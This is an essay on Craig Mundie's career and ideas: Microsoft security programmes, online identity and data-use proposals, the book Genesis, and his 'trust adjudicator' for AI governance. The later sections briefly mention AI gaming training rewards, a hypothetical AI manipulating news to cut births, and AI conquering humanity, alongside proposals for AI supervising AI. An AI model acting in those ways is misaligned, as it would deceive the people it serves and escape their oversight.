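# Craig Mundie on the promise and perils of AI: "Genesis" and the proposals that followed

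## Mundie's career and views on computer security before "Genesis", 1982–2023

Craig Mundie (born 1949) is an American computer engineer and businessman who was Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer from 2006 to 2012. With Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, he wrote *Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, published in November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death. The book is about what happens to human knowledge, government and wealth as machines overtake people in many kinds of thinking. Mundie has since proposed a "trust adjudicator", a software layer that would check an AI system's planned actions against a society's rules.

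Before turning to AI, Mundie oversaw Microsoft's work on security and privacy from 2001 and advised three US presidents on technology. Some of his AI proposals resemble ideas he put forward in that period, especially the idea that software should check a rule before a program may act. Those earlier proposals drew detailed criticism, some of which also applies to his AI proposals.

In 1982 Mundie co-founded Alliant Computer Systems, a maker of small supercomputers, and later became its chief executive. Alliant filed for bankruptcy in 1992. The same year he joined Microsoft to set up its Consumer Platforms Division, which developed software for devices other than personal computers, including the Windows CE operating system for handheld machines. When Bill Gates began to step back from daily work at Microsoft in 2006, Mundie and the software designer Ray Ozzie divided Gates's duties. Mundie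 took long-term strategy and Microsoft Research, one of the largest computer-science research organisations in the world, according to Edge's *Craig Mundie*. In speeches during those years he promoted the "natural user interface", meaning control of computers by speech, touch and gesture. He became senior adviser to the chief executive in late 2012 and retired in 2014.

### Trustworthy Computing

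Mundie had little experience of security or privacy when Microsoft gave him responsibility for both in early 2001. Mundie and Leach (2008) spoke on stage at the RSA Conference, a security industry meeting, where Mundie recalled that the security staff wanted perfect identification of everyone and everything online, while the privacy staff wanted perfect anonymity. Each group thought getting its wish would solve most of its own problems, and Mundie concluded that the company would have to keep balancing the two.

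The programme that followed took shape at the end of 2001, as Michael Howard, a Microsoft security specialist, recounts in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). That December, Howard spent two hours explaining software vulnerabilities to Gates and left him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*. A few days after Gates had read it, Mundie proposed four priorities for the company: reliable products, security, privacy and business conduct. Gates accepted them as the basis of Trustworthy Computing, which he announced to all employees in a memo on January 15, 2002. In the memo, which Microsoft has published, Gates credits months of work with Mundie's group.

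Gates asked for software with far fewer security flaws, and for fixes that would reach customers automatically. He also wanted systems to recover from failures by themselves and users to control how companies used their data. Analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2002) pointed out that security would now take precedence over new features. This was a real sacrifice for a company that sold its products on features. In February 2002 some 7,000 Microsoft programmers stopped development for special security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a conference slide drawing on a New York Times report.

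Early results were mixed. By the first anniversary Microsoft had spent $200 million, but Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* (2003) observed that two self-spreading worms, one before the launch and one a year after it, had each caused more than $1 billion in damage. Both worms exploited flaws that Microsoft had already patched, so part of the problem was that customers had not installed the patches. In an interview for eWeek's *Trusting in Microsoft*, Mundie rejected bug counts, vulnerability reports and privacy breaches as measures of the programme, and complained that people in computing treat a system as either perfect or worthless. This is a fair point about security, but rejecting those measures left outsiders with little to check the company's progress against.

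The more durable change was in how Microsoft wrote software. Ten years on, Microsoft said one of the initiative's best-known outcomes was the Security Development Lifecycle, a procedure that makes product teams look for security risks while they design, write and test a program. Mundie compared computer security to crime, which societies fight without end, and told the RSA audience in 2008 that Microsoft's progress had been more remedial than proactive. As the company hardened its operating system, attackers had moved on to applications such as Office.

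### The "driver's license" for the Internet

By then Mundie expected the next gains to come from knowing who and what was on a network. End to End Trust, the plan he presented in 2008, would have let computers verify the device, the operating system, the applications, the person and the origin of the data. People would often need to prove only one fact about themselves, so a user could show a website a certificate of being over 18 and disclose nothing else. Permissions could also depend on a role, so that any doctor on duty in an emergency room could open a patient's record. Because privacy laws differ between countries, Mundie wanted programs to be able to determine automatically whether an action was legal in a given place. Microsoft researchers had already written a computer language, SecPAL, for stating who may do what, where and when.

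Mundie made his best-known and much blunter remark on the subject at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2010, when he compared using the Internet to driving a car. Goldy (2010) set out the analogy in *Why does Microsoft's Craig Mundie hate America?*, a post on a Seattle political blog. A driver needs a license, an inspection and insurance, and can lose the license for breaking the law. Internet users would likewise have to authenticate themselves and could lose access for misconduct. The mention of an inspection suggests that the computer, as well as its user, would need to pass a test.

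Mundie gave a fuller version that October at the World Policy Conference. Mundie (2010) noted that governments already issue birth certificates and passports, and argued that people would need similarly well-proven credentials for certain transactions, most obviously those involving bank accounts. A "Wild, Wild West" part of the Internet would remain, where people would be harder to trace.

He then compared computer security to public health. During the SARS epidemic, airports screened travellers for fever, and officials could quarantine sick passengers without their consent. There were no consistent rules for quarantining infected computers, so criminals could keep large numbers of hijacked machines, known as botnets, and use them to launch further attacks. Mundie wanted an international body like the World Health Organization to share information about outbreaks and agree on when to isolate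 a machine.

Mundie argued that governments should cooperate because purely passive defence was weak. He likened firewalls and antivirus software to castles with moats in an age of cruise missiles. Governments could pool intelligence and respond to attacks together, and he thought a small group of states, a "Cyber Five", could begin under their existing laws without waiting for a universal agreement. The comparison with public health is weaker on procedure, because public health law generally specifies who may order a quarantine and how a person can contest it, and Mundie did not say who would do this for computers.

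Lauren Weinstein, an Internet policy activist, immediately opposed the Davos remark on the NNSquad mailing list, calling the idea "incredibly dangerous" and objecting on grounds of free speech. Roy Levin, who then directed Microsoft Research's Silicon Valley laboratory, defended Mundie. In the email exchange *Microsoft's Police State Vision?*, Levin (2010) complained that the press had reported the sound bite but missed the substance, and pointed to a fuller account by a journalist who had attended the panel. Weinstein (2010) replied that this account made the call for forced authentication even more explicit.

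Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, defended anonymity in more detail in a set of slides that names Mundie's proposal (Bellovin, 2010). He noted that anonymity protects whistleblowers and that American law strongly protects anonymous political speech. Mundie had partly addressed this concern in 2008, when he accepted that some zones of the Internet should allow complete anonymity, while others, such as an online playground for children, should admit only people with known identities. But a license that a person can lose for misconduct is hard to reconcile with free entry to the anonymous zones. If the ban does not cover those zones, offenders can move there, and if it does, someone has to identify the people who enter.

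Bellovin also doubted that authentication would do much for security. In July 2010, as the White House was drafting its own strategy for online identity, Bellovin's *Comments on the National Strategy for Trusted Identities in Cyberspace* (2010) argued that the biggest problem "was and is buggy code". The same diagnosis had led to Trustworthy Computing eight years earlier. A contributor to the Interesting People mailing list added that criminals already controlled enormous numbers of computers and stolen passwords, so an attack from a hijacked machine would carry its owner's license.

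### Regulating the use of data

In "Privacy Pragmatism," an essay in *Next Tech*, the March/April 2014 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, Mundie argued that the law should focus less on who collects personal data and more on what they do with it. A presidential panel on which he served reached much the same conclusion two months later.

Most privacy law requires companies to tell people what they collect and to get their permission. Mundie began the essay by arguing that this no longer works, because phones, cameras and tollbooths gather data without giving people a chance to agree, and because companies can infer sensitive facts from public information. People who do click "agree" rarely know what they have accepted. One program's 5,700-word agreement gave its maker the right to use customers' computers to generate Bitcoins. Limits on collection would also prevent benefits that nobody can foresee.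 Mundie's example was a 2011 study in which researchers at the health-care company Kaiser Permanente searched the records of 3.2 million people, which doctors had gathered for other purposes, and found a link between mothers' antidepressant use and autism in their children.

Mundie proposed attaching rules to personal data itself instead of relying on consent when the data is collected. Software would put each item of data in a "wrapper" of metadata stating its permitted uses. A program would need approval to unwrap the data, which would depend on verifying the identities of the user, the application and the computer running it, as well as the user's role. A researcher studying an epidemic could then open a set of health records with an approved application, while an actuary setting insurance prices could not. Regulators would audit the applications, and courts would treat misuse as a crime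 as serious as fraud. People who did not want to write their own rules could let an organisation they trusted choose for them.

Mundie took the model from digital rights management, the technology that stops buyers from freely copying films and songs. He acknowledged that a film has one owner, whereas personal data is widely scattered. A system can honour a person's wishes about their data only if it can connect those wishes to a verified identity. His plan for privacy therefore depended on the kind of online identification that privacy advocates had attacked in 2010.

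The panel was the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists, engineers and executives. President Obama had asked it in January 2014 to study the technical side of privacy. Mundie was one of nine members of the working group that produced the resulting report, *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), as was Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman. The computer scientist Susan Graham and the computational biologist William Press led the group, so the report is not Mundie's own work, but it cites his "Privacy Pragmatism" and calls that article's explanation of the issue "cogent".

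PCAST gave the argument a firmer technical basis. Nobody can tell when data is collected what it will reveal, because analysts may later combine it with other data or invent new methods. Removing names offers little protection. The report cites an experiment in which researchers matched public genetic profiles to voter rolls and other records, and correctly identified 84 to 97 percent of the profiles for which they had names. Deletion is also unreliable, because copies persist. PCAST described consent as a kind of market failure, in which a company's lawyers draft the terms and the customer spends a few seconds on them. It concluded that harm occurs when someone uses data, and that regulators can identify and punish specific uses.

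According to the report, the kind of system Mundie wanted would also need rules that travelled with every copy of the data and resisted tampering. When a program combined several sources, the system would have to work out new rules for the result. Some of this already existed in software that contractors had developed mainly for American intelligence agencies. PCAST nevertheless advised governments to specify the outcomes they wanted rather than a particular technology, and it did not endorse a compulsory wrapper.

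Critics replied that data nobody collects cannot leak, which was the main point of *Data Minding*, a response to Mundie in *Foreign Affairs*. *Data Minding* also argued that consent supports the other protections, such as the right to inspect and correct one's records, that penalties come after the harm, and that regulators already missed most breaches. It added that others had proposed the wrapper many times over the previous decade and it had never caught on. The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher in *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions* (2014). He named both Mundie and PCAST and described the campaign as lobbying by American business, reasoning that companies that already hold the data can gradually loosen the limits on its use.

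PCAST had cited the scholar Helen Nissenbaum's work on context in support of its view, but she raised a more philosophical objection. In a lecture summarised in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use* (Schneier, 2016), she argued that the problem is domination, meaning one party's ability to interfere in another's affairs. On this view, a company that holds a person's data has power over that person even if it never misuses the data.

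PCAST's own evidence partly supports the critics. In 2013 thieves stole debit card numbers and PINs from the retailer Target, although the PINs had been unencrypted only for moments. A wrapper has the same weakness, because a program must open it to use the data inside, and a malicious program can keep a copy. Mundie's scheme would restrain companies that fear prosecution, but it would do much less to stop thieves. Limiting data collection is a better protection against them.

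### Government advice, OpenAI and Kissinger

Mundie sat on two other bodies concerned with national security. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) is a group of industry executives that advises the president on keeping communications networks secure and working in an emergency. President Clinton named Mundie to it in August 2000, and he served for ten years under three presidents, according to Planet Word's *Craig Mundie*. He was also a member of the Markle Foundation's task force on national security, according to the Institute for Systems Biology's *Craig Mundie*. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the task force recommended ways for government agencies to share intelligence while protecting civil liberties.

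Mundie came to AI through OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. COSM's *Craig Mundie*, a speaker biography apparently from 2019, lists OpenAI and Microsoft among the organisations he advised. *Book Launch* (2024), an event notice from the Washington research institute CSIS, still named him as an OpenAI adviser.

His part in bringing Microsoft and OpenAI together is less certain. The business magazine Worth reported in 2023 that he "played a role facilitating agreement with OpenAI", without describing the role. Mundie may well have helped, but court filings that GeekWire examined point to other people as the decision-makers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, drove the decision to invest $1 billion in 2019. The connection is still relevant when Mundie discusses AI companies, as in the Worth article, where he applauded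 OpenAI for releasing its systems early and learning from their use before settling on a long-term strategy.

Mundie described how *Genesis* began in an interview for Top Traders Unplugged's *The AI Revolution That Will Redefine What It Means to Be Human* (2026). By his account, he had known Schmidt for about 40 years, since Alliant worked with Sun Microsystems, where Schmidt was employed, and had worked with Kissinger for more than 25. Mundie and Schmidt helped plan the programme of an annual meeting that included a discussion of AI. Kissinger heard the discussion, was struck by the prospect of machines that would exceed human abilities, and spent a year or more learning about the subject. He then wrote a first book on AI, *The Age of AI* (2021), with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and asked Mundie to edit it.

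Mundie told Kissinger that the book explained the benefits and risks well but not what to do about them. He had been thinking about that question since his early work with OpenAI, and the two men began to discuss his ideas in their fortnightly conversations. Eventually Kissinger proposed that they write a book of their own, and Schmidt, who had things to add to the first one, joined them. Mundie and Schmidt finished it just after Kissinger died in November 2023.

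## What "Genesis" says AI will do to knowledge, government and wealth

Little, Brown published *Genesis* on November 19, 2024. Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt (2024) wrote it with Eleanor Runde. Its eight chapters form three parts. The first part covers discovery, the brain and reality, the second covers politics, security, prosperity and science, and the third is a single chapter on strategy.

Schmidt has said that Kissinger led the writing and editing. According to Schmidt, as Losey relates in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, Kissinger finished the last chapter in the week before he died. Schmidt also recalled the moment when Kissinger grasped the power of the technology. Kissinger had asked to try the latest models from the AI company Anthropic, and its head, Dario Amodei, told him to come up with a question. Kissinger asked for the design of a new religion that would spread rapidly,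 and the detailed plan astonished him.

The book's central argument has five steps:

1. Machines will surpass people in many kinds of thinking, and a single machine will combine more fields of knowledge than any person can.
2. They will reach correct conclusions by routes that people cannot follow.
3. People will come to rely on those conclusions, and may give up their own judgment in science, government and war.
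4. The same machines could bring great wealth and knowledge, so people will keep building them.
5. People therefore need to decide soon how to fit the machines to human values and how to share what they produce.

"Genesis" predicts that money, ego and power will keep AI research going, and gives humanity a decade "at most" to get things right, according to Reiss's (2025) Spectator review, *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*.

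In the foreword to Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt's *Genesis*, the historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, attributes the book's optimism to Mundie and Schmidt and its recurring warnings to Kissinger. That division may explain why Publishers Weekly's 2024 review found that the forecasts careened between dystopia and utopia. Ferguson leans toward the warnings. He notes that scientists built the first atomic bomb in little more than five years, but the first nuclear power plant did not open until 1951, and the world now has about 12,500 warheads and 436 reactors. Comparing the totals is crude, but the order of events supports his point that a technology's benefits need not arrive before its dangers.

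### Discovery

The opening chapter of *Genesis* compares AI with human explorers. Magellan's expedition set out in 1519 with about 270 people on five ships, and 18 survivors completed the voyage. Ernest Shackleton turned back 97 miles from the South Pole because his party could not have gone on and returned alive. A machine, by contrast, can test an idea, fail and try again without fear or physical danger, according to SoBrief's unofficial summary of the book.

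Leonardo da Vinci and John von Neumann mastered several fields, but such people are rare, and even they had only one lifetime. According to survival8's *Discovery (Chapter 1)* (2026), a blog summary, "Genesis" pictures knowledge as a group of islands, each a field such as physics or medicine, joined by rock under the water. An "AI polymath", a machine with expert knowledge of many fields, could map the sea floor. Mundie made a similar claim in 2023, telling Worth that the machines' most significant power would be their "polymathic ability to reason in high-dimensional spaces", which roughly means weighing many variables together.

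The comparison with Magellan is imperfect because his crew came home with observations that nobody in Europe had made before. A machine that learns from existing text and data can find connections that people have missed, but many scientific questions need a new measurement, which takes a laboratory, money and time. The chapter's reasoning is more convincing for fields where progress depends mostly on thinking.

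### The Brain and Reality

The next two chapters are about what happens to human understanding when machines know more than people do. The argument starts with how engineers build these systems. A programmer writes the rules for ordinary software, but in machine learning a program adjusts a huge number of internal values until its outputs fit its training data, and nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. Engineers can build a system that gives correct answers without being able to explain how it reached them. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that professional players at first took for a mistake. *Genesis* calls this kind of output "information without explanation", a phrase that the New York Journal of Books reviewer thought captured the danger well.

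Kissinger had worried about the consequences since 2018, when he published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "How the Enlightenment Ends". For several centuries, scientists have expected anyone who claims to know something to give reasons that others can examine. If machines are usually right but cannot give their reasons, people may simply learn to obey them. *Genesis* warns that this could "catalyze a return to a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". It also predicts "diminished inquisitiveness" as people leave more of the search for knowledge to AI, in a passage that Smith quotes in a review also titled *Genesis*.

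But people can often test an answer without following the reasoning behind it. Go players learned that AlphaGo's move was good by watching the rest of the game, and a biologist can check a predicted protein shape in the laboratory. Someone who accepted a priest's word about the heavens had no comparable test. The danger is therefore greatest where no test exists or the result comes decades later, as with many political decisions.

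Mundie has also questioned how strange the machines are. In an interview with the podcaster Lynn Thoman, *AI Will Transform the World*, he said that nobody understands how the human brain works either, and that engineers can at least watch an AI system while it runs. This is a reasonable reply, although people have thousands of years of experience with how human experts go wrong and very little with how machines do.

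Library Journal's reviewer wrote that this part of *Genesis* presents AI as an unstoppable force that most people will soon be unable to comprehend, but offers no persuasive or scientific argument for the claim. One of the book's figures illustrates the problem. The book says that the average AI supercomputer is "120 million times faster" than the human brain, a number that Kirkus Reviews repeats without comment in its mixed 2024 review. Smith quotes it alongside Bill Gates's remark that signals in a silicon chip travel 100,000 times faster than signals in the brain. The two ratios differ by a factor of 1,200 because they measure different things, and neither measures intelligence.

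"Genesis" also predicts that machines will form conclusions about history, the universe and themselves, "developing a rudimentary self-consciousness in the process". Publishers Weekly objected that this belief in machine sentience rests only on faith in technological progress. Self-consciousness also doesn't follow from forming conclusions about oneself, since a system can produce accurate statements about itself without having any experiences.

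Some of the book's descriptions of AI were out of date by the time it appeared. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) quotes a prediction that machine intelligence would at some stage feel "eerily similar to the intelligence of the animals". The review says this was plausible for the best systems of 2021 or 2022, but that by the end of 2024 the best systems seemed more like human children. Kissinger's death and the year's delay before publication probably explain part of this.

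### Politics

The chapter on politics begins with the Spanish arrival in Mexico in 1519. Montezuma, the Aztec emperor, met the Spaniards, took their advice and became their hostage, and they then took over his empire. Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025), an article based on an interview with Schmidt, calls this the unsettling start to a chapter about whether AI might conquer humanity. The parallel is imperfect because the Aztecs did not make the Spaniards, whereas AI developers choose what their systems learn from. Mundie told Thoman that people have this kind of control, "at least for the time being".

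"Genesis" then takes up an old dispute about who should rule. Plato wanted a philosopher-king wise enough to govern alone. Aristotle preferred to spread power among citizens, since nobody could know enough to rule without them. In the twentieth century, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued similarly against central planning, because useful knowledge is scattered across society and no planner can collect it. These objections are weaker if one AI system can take in economic, demographic and military data together, as "Genesis" predicts. survival8's *Politics (Ch.4)* (2026) describes a compromise in which the machine takes the philosopher's role as an adviser and elected leaders still decide.

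Kissinger had wanted something like this for more than fifty years. According to Ferguson's foreword, he complained in a January 1968 paper for the politician Nelson Rockefeller that senior officials had more information than they could handle in a crisis. He thought computers could keep them up to date on likely trouble spots and give them practical options, with the probable consequences of each. After a year as President Nixon's national security adviser, Kissinger tried to get such a computer, but the CIA refused.

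A government would still have to choose its goals, however much information it had. A machine might recommend a policy that does the most for humanity over the long run but harms people alive today, and no amount of data can settle whether to accept that trade-off. Schmidt faced the same problem when he imagined giving an AI system a constitution and letting it govern, because somebody would have to write the constitution. He also expected people to revolt against a perfect computer that told them what to do, since human societies allow for compromise and some mistakes. He concluded that he preferred democracy. The Kirkus reviewer remarked that autocrats might find rule by AI more attractive.

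Keeping AI as an adviser solves less than it seems to. A president who cannot follow its reasoning but knows it has usually been right would need great confidence to overrule it. Courts, journalists and opposition parties could not examine the reasons either. The concern in "Genesis" about unexplained authority is most plausible here, and an elected leader's signature on the decision would do little to remove it.

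Most of these systems belong to private companies, and *Genesis* warns that a few companies could leave governments "enfeebled". Coleman's *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, a favourable review in the journal American Diplomacy, describes the account of corporate power as perhaps the book's most compelling part. Leaders of such companies nevertheless praised the book, and Hachette Book Group's page for *Genesis* carries endorsements from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Publishers routinely ask their authors' acquaintances for praise, but Mundie was an adviser to both companies, so readers should not treat these endorsements as independent judgments.

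### Prosperity

"Genesis" introduces its chapter on wealth with the Sampo, a magical mill in the Finnish epic *Kalevala* that produces endless grain, salt and gold. One ruler keeps it from everyone else, others fight for it, and it ends up at the bottom of the sea. The book suggests that AI could produce abundance on a similar scale and start a similar fight over who owns it.

"Genesis" argues that economic growth depends on invention, invention depends on intelligence, and machines will supply intelligence in quantity. Factories, materials and energy systems would improve, and robots would take over much of the labour. AI might also find cheap "synthetic substitutes" for oil and gas. Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt word their main claim cautiously, saying that AI "could conceivably be harnessed" to raise the basic level of human wealth and well-being.

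"Genesis" considers several ways to share the gains from AI. Governments could tax AI profits or land, the public could own part of the systems, or a company's exclusive rights could expire after a set time. survival8's *Prosperity (Ch.6)* (2026) also mentions a global financial system that would automatically pay individuals a share of the wealth AI generates, and Smith describes a similar plan to hand out divisible units of that wealth.

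All these schemes need an institution strong enough to impose them, but "Genesis" warns elsewhere that the companies that own AI may gain "totalizing" economic and political power, in a passage quoted by Balakrishnan (2024) in an admiring newspaper review also titled *Genesis*. A government too weak to regulate those companies would also struggle to tax them, and the book does not explain how it would recover the necessary strength.

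Lack of internet access is a further obstacle. In *Machines Are Surpassing Humans in Intelligence*, an interview with Salvi (2024) for Entrepreneur, Mundie said that AI could give students in poor communities personal teaching in the style of Socrates. But "Genesis" notes that more than 2.6 billion people had no internet connection in 2023.

"Genesis" treats the loss of paid work as less troubling than the possibility that people will become "primarily passive consumers of AI-generated content". It offers "the rich and the retired" as models for a life without paid work and predicts that most people will eventually choose activity, working "not for pay, but for pleasure and pride". The Kirkus reviewer found the chapter's answers to the problem of leisure ingenious but doubted that the subject was controversial. The comparison with the rich and the retired overlooks a central difficulty. Someone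 living on a share of AI profits would depend on whoever set its size, whereas rich people own their wealth and many retired people have earned a pension.

Mundie has gone further in interviews than the book. He told Thoman that conflicts over energy, water, food and air "can be made to go away", though people could still choose to fight. Over the next 30 to 50 years, he said, there would be "no technological reason" for the world's present problems with climate, energy and food to persist. He also called short-term concerns about energy, water and cost "complete red herrings", because he expects fusion power and better chips to arrive in time. Hachette's page lists fusion energy among the fields in which Mundie invests in or advises young companies, so he has a stake in that forecast.

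American voters have taken the short-term concerns seriously. On November 3, 2026, they decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states and sided against the industry in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). The votes cannot refute a prediction about the 2050s or later, but they do count against calling these concerns "red herrings", since households pay their electricity bills now and the machines that are supposed to end scarcity have to be housed somewhere. Local opposition could delay the abundance Mundie expects even if he is right about the technology.

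### Science

The science chapter's main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its database covers more than 200 million of them. Researchers could use similar tools to find the causes of diseases, design drugs and detect illness before symptoms become severe. The authors also discuss gene editing, longer lives and new ways to remove carbon from the air, although they treat climate engineering as a supplement to other action. They expect AI to judge "with exceptional accuracy" which lines of research are most promising. Publishers Weekly complained that they paid too little attention to AI's well-documented limitations.

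In mathematics, the forecast that machines would discover things beyond human reach has held up well. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents, systems that choose and carry out actions themselves, had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Two months later a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

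Nobody has to take these results on trust, because proof-checking software, which goes through an argument one logical step at a time, has confirmed both. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had read and understood the proof of that conjecture too. AI can also make human reasoning easier to trust. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by Axiom Math, describes how dozens of AI agents converted a human proof of about 15,000 pages into a form that a computer could check, and exposed several errors, most of them minor. So far, mathematics offers little support for the fear of unexplained authority, but it is a favourable case because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion.

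Most sciences also need experiments, and the gains there have been less even. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. But about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

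The time savings are the scientists' own estimates, and Google has an interest in a high figure. The growing backlog is more credible coming from Google because it is less flattering to AI. It also bears directly on the comparison of AI to an explorer in "Genesis". For now, many of the scientists have more ideas than they can pursue. If AI could already pick out the most promising ideas as accurately as "Genesis" expects, they should be able to discard more of the weak ones and shorten the queue.

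## Aligning AI with human values: from "Genesis" to the trust adjudicator, 2024–2026

Most of *Genesis* is about how machines may affect people. The last chapter, "Strategy", is about how people should respond. Kissinger and colleagues reduce the choice to one question, which Losey quotes: "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?"

### Changing people or changing machines

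The chapter borrows the idea of coevolution from biology. As survival8's *Strategy (Ch.8)* (2026) recounts, hummingbirds developed long beaks while certain flowers developed long funnels to match. People and AI might adapt to each other in a similar way. People could adapt through brain–computer interfaces, which connect the brain's electrical signals directly to a device. A society might even breed a hereditary line of people designed to work with AI.

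The authors advise against going that far. The Washington Times (2024) quotes their warning that genetic redesign could split humanity "into multiple lines, some infinitely more powerful than others". People who owed their mental abilities to AI would also come to depend on it biologically and psychologically. In passages that Losey quotes, the authors call extreme self-redesign "generally undesirable" and say that a biological upgrade might backfire and limit people further.

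They are less firm about milder changes. Bayesian Investor read them as cautiously optimistic about brain–computer interfaces, and thought they either had too much faith in the interfaces or underestimated how fast AI was moving. That speed is a strong argument against trying to keep up with AI at all, since a human generation takes more than twenty years and AI companies release better models every few months.

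"Genesis" therefore proposes making machines more like people while people still can. This is its version of alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend and value. Mundie and his co-authors would prefer that nobody create a machine more intelligent than humans until it is properly aligned.

### Human dignity

Making machines more human requires some account of what a human being is. *Genesis* starts with dignity, in a passage reproduced in technologyreadingnote's *Defining Humanity* (2025). It cites the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people have inherent worth because they can reason morally, and that nobody may treat a person merely as a means to an end. It then gives its own definition, in which dignity belongs to creatures who are born vulnerable and mortal, who therefore live with insecurity and fear, and who still use their freedom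 to choose what they think is good over what they think is evil.

By this definition AI probably has no dignity, since it is not born, does not die and feels no fear. "Genesis" would treat an AI system with a personality as a literary character like Hamlet, who is only "a picture of a human" and can never make a new choice. Bayesian Investor called the argument a "confused mix" of weak morality and limited understanding of where AI is headed. The comparison with Hamlet fails in one important respect, because an AI agent can take actions that nobody scripted, and those actions are the reason it needs rules.

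The definition also fits some people poorly. "Genesis" admits that it may exclude someone who is conscious but cannot respond, and suggests that a person who has gained dignity should keep it. That does not cover newborns, who have not yet chosen anything. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights avoids the problem by attributing dignity to all human beings from birth.

"Genesis" proposes using the concept of dignity to make human importance count in a machine's decisions, alongside ordinary measures such as value and power. It gives mercy as an example of something that mathematics may not capture but that a machine might absorb. It concedes that dignity alone is not enough and leaves the other attributes for later thinkers to add.

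### Written rules and doxa

Developers have two common ways to align a machine, and both have gaps. They can write explicit rules, which fail in situations that nobody foresaw. Or they can reward the machine for behaviour that people approve of, but it may find ways to earn the reward without doing what they wanted.

*Genesis* uses the Greek term "doxa" for the shared, mostly unwritten beliefs that guide how people behave, such as the belief that a dinner guest should not read the host's diary. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used the term for the assumptions people absorb long before they learn any law. According to survival8, *Genesis* suggests that AI might pick up doxa by observing human behaviour on a huge scale, much as language models learned grammar from text. The AI would then have layers of guidance, from international agreements and national laws down to local customs and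 everyday habits.

Observing behaviour is an unreliable way to learn doxa, which concerns what people believe they ought to do, because people often behave badly. A machine that watched traffic would learn that many drivers exceed the speed limit, but it would still have to work out whether speeding is acceptable or merely common.

"Genesis" also rejects a single global morality. It says that "no single culture should expect to dictate to another" the morality of its machines, so an AI system would have to learn different rules for each country and ideally for each user, within some basic limits. But Mundie and his co-authors did not think learning would be enough. The Washington Times quotes them as saying that "training an AI to understand us and then sitting back and hoping" for respect is not a safe strategy. They suggested that AI systems might have to supervise other AI systems, and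 Mundie has spent much of the time since publication developing that idea.

### AI as a "new species"

Mundie argues that AI will not remain a tool. Thomas Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist and a friend of Mundie's for more than two decades, quoted him on this in a March 2025 column that the *Oman Observer* reprinted as *Create a global architecture of trust, governance over AI* (2025). Mundie predicted that "we will have birthed a new species — the super intelligent machine", probably before the end of President Trump's term. This species would be made of silicon rather than carbon, and Mundie said people should start planning to coexist and "ultimately coevolve with it".

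The phrase is hard to reconcile with the book's comparison of AI to a character in a play. It is also stronger than Mundie needs, since his argument depends only on machines acquiring agency, which he defined for Thoman as the ability to make decisions and act on them. Thoman asked what would stop an AI system from manipulating the news to reduce births if it identified humans as the cause of global warming. Mundie replied that the answer depends on the rules the system follows, and that society cannot leave those rules to each developer's best efforts. He thinks "safety" and "alignment" are both questions of whether people can trust the machines and one another's use of them.

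In January 2025 Mundie presented an "architecture of trust" at the University of Oxford. According to Lang's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, it combined technical and legal strategies with international adjudication, policies to support the adjudication, geopolitical analysis and enforced non-proliferation. Mundie wanted AI to carry out the adjudication, and he wanted to preserve competition between developers. He also complained that public attitudes were "over-indexed to the downsides" of AI.

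### How the trust adjudicator would work

The fullest published account is another Friedman column, *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, from September 2025. Friedman wrote that he relied heavily on Mundie's thinking and considered him a partner in forming the thesis, so it is often hard to tell whose idea is whose. Friedman does attribute three principles to Mundie.

The first principle is that only AI can regulate AI, because the technology spreads and changes too fast for human overseers. *Genesis* had already argued, in its chapter on security, that AI itself would have to manage some of AI's risks. The second is that every AI-enabled system should contain an independent "trust adjudicator", built jointly by the United States, China and any other willing countries. The third is that Washington and Beijing should set up three working groups, modelled on American and Soviet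 arms control. A technical group would make the adjudicator work across models and devices, a legal group would draft the laws for adopting it, and a diplomatic group would recruit other countries and find ways to protect members from those that refused. Systems that did not comply could not trade or connect with the members' "zone of trusted AI".

Mundie described the mechanism as "essentially a wrapper around an existing AI" in a conversation with Friedman, part of which Joly MacFie posted to an academic mailing list (MacFie, in *Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance*). His 2014 essay "Privacy Pragmatism" had proposed a wrapper around personal data, and this one would go around the AI that uses the data.

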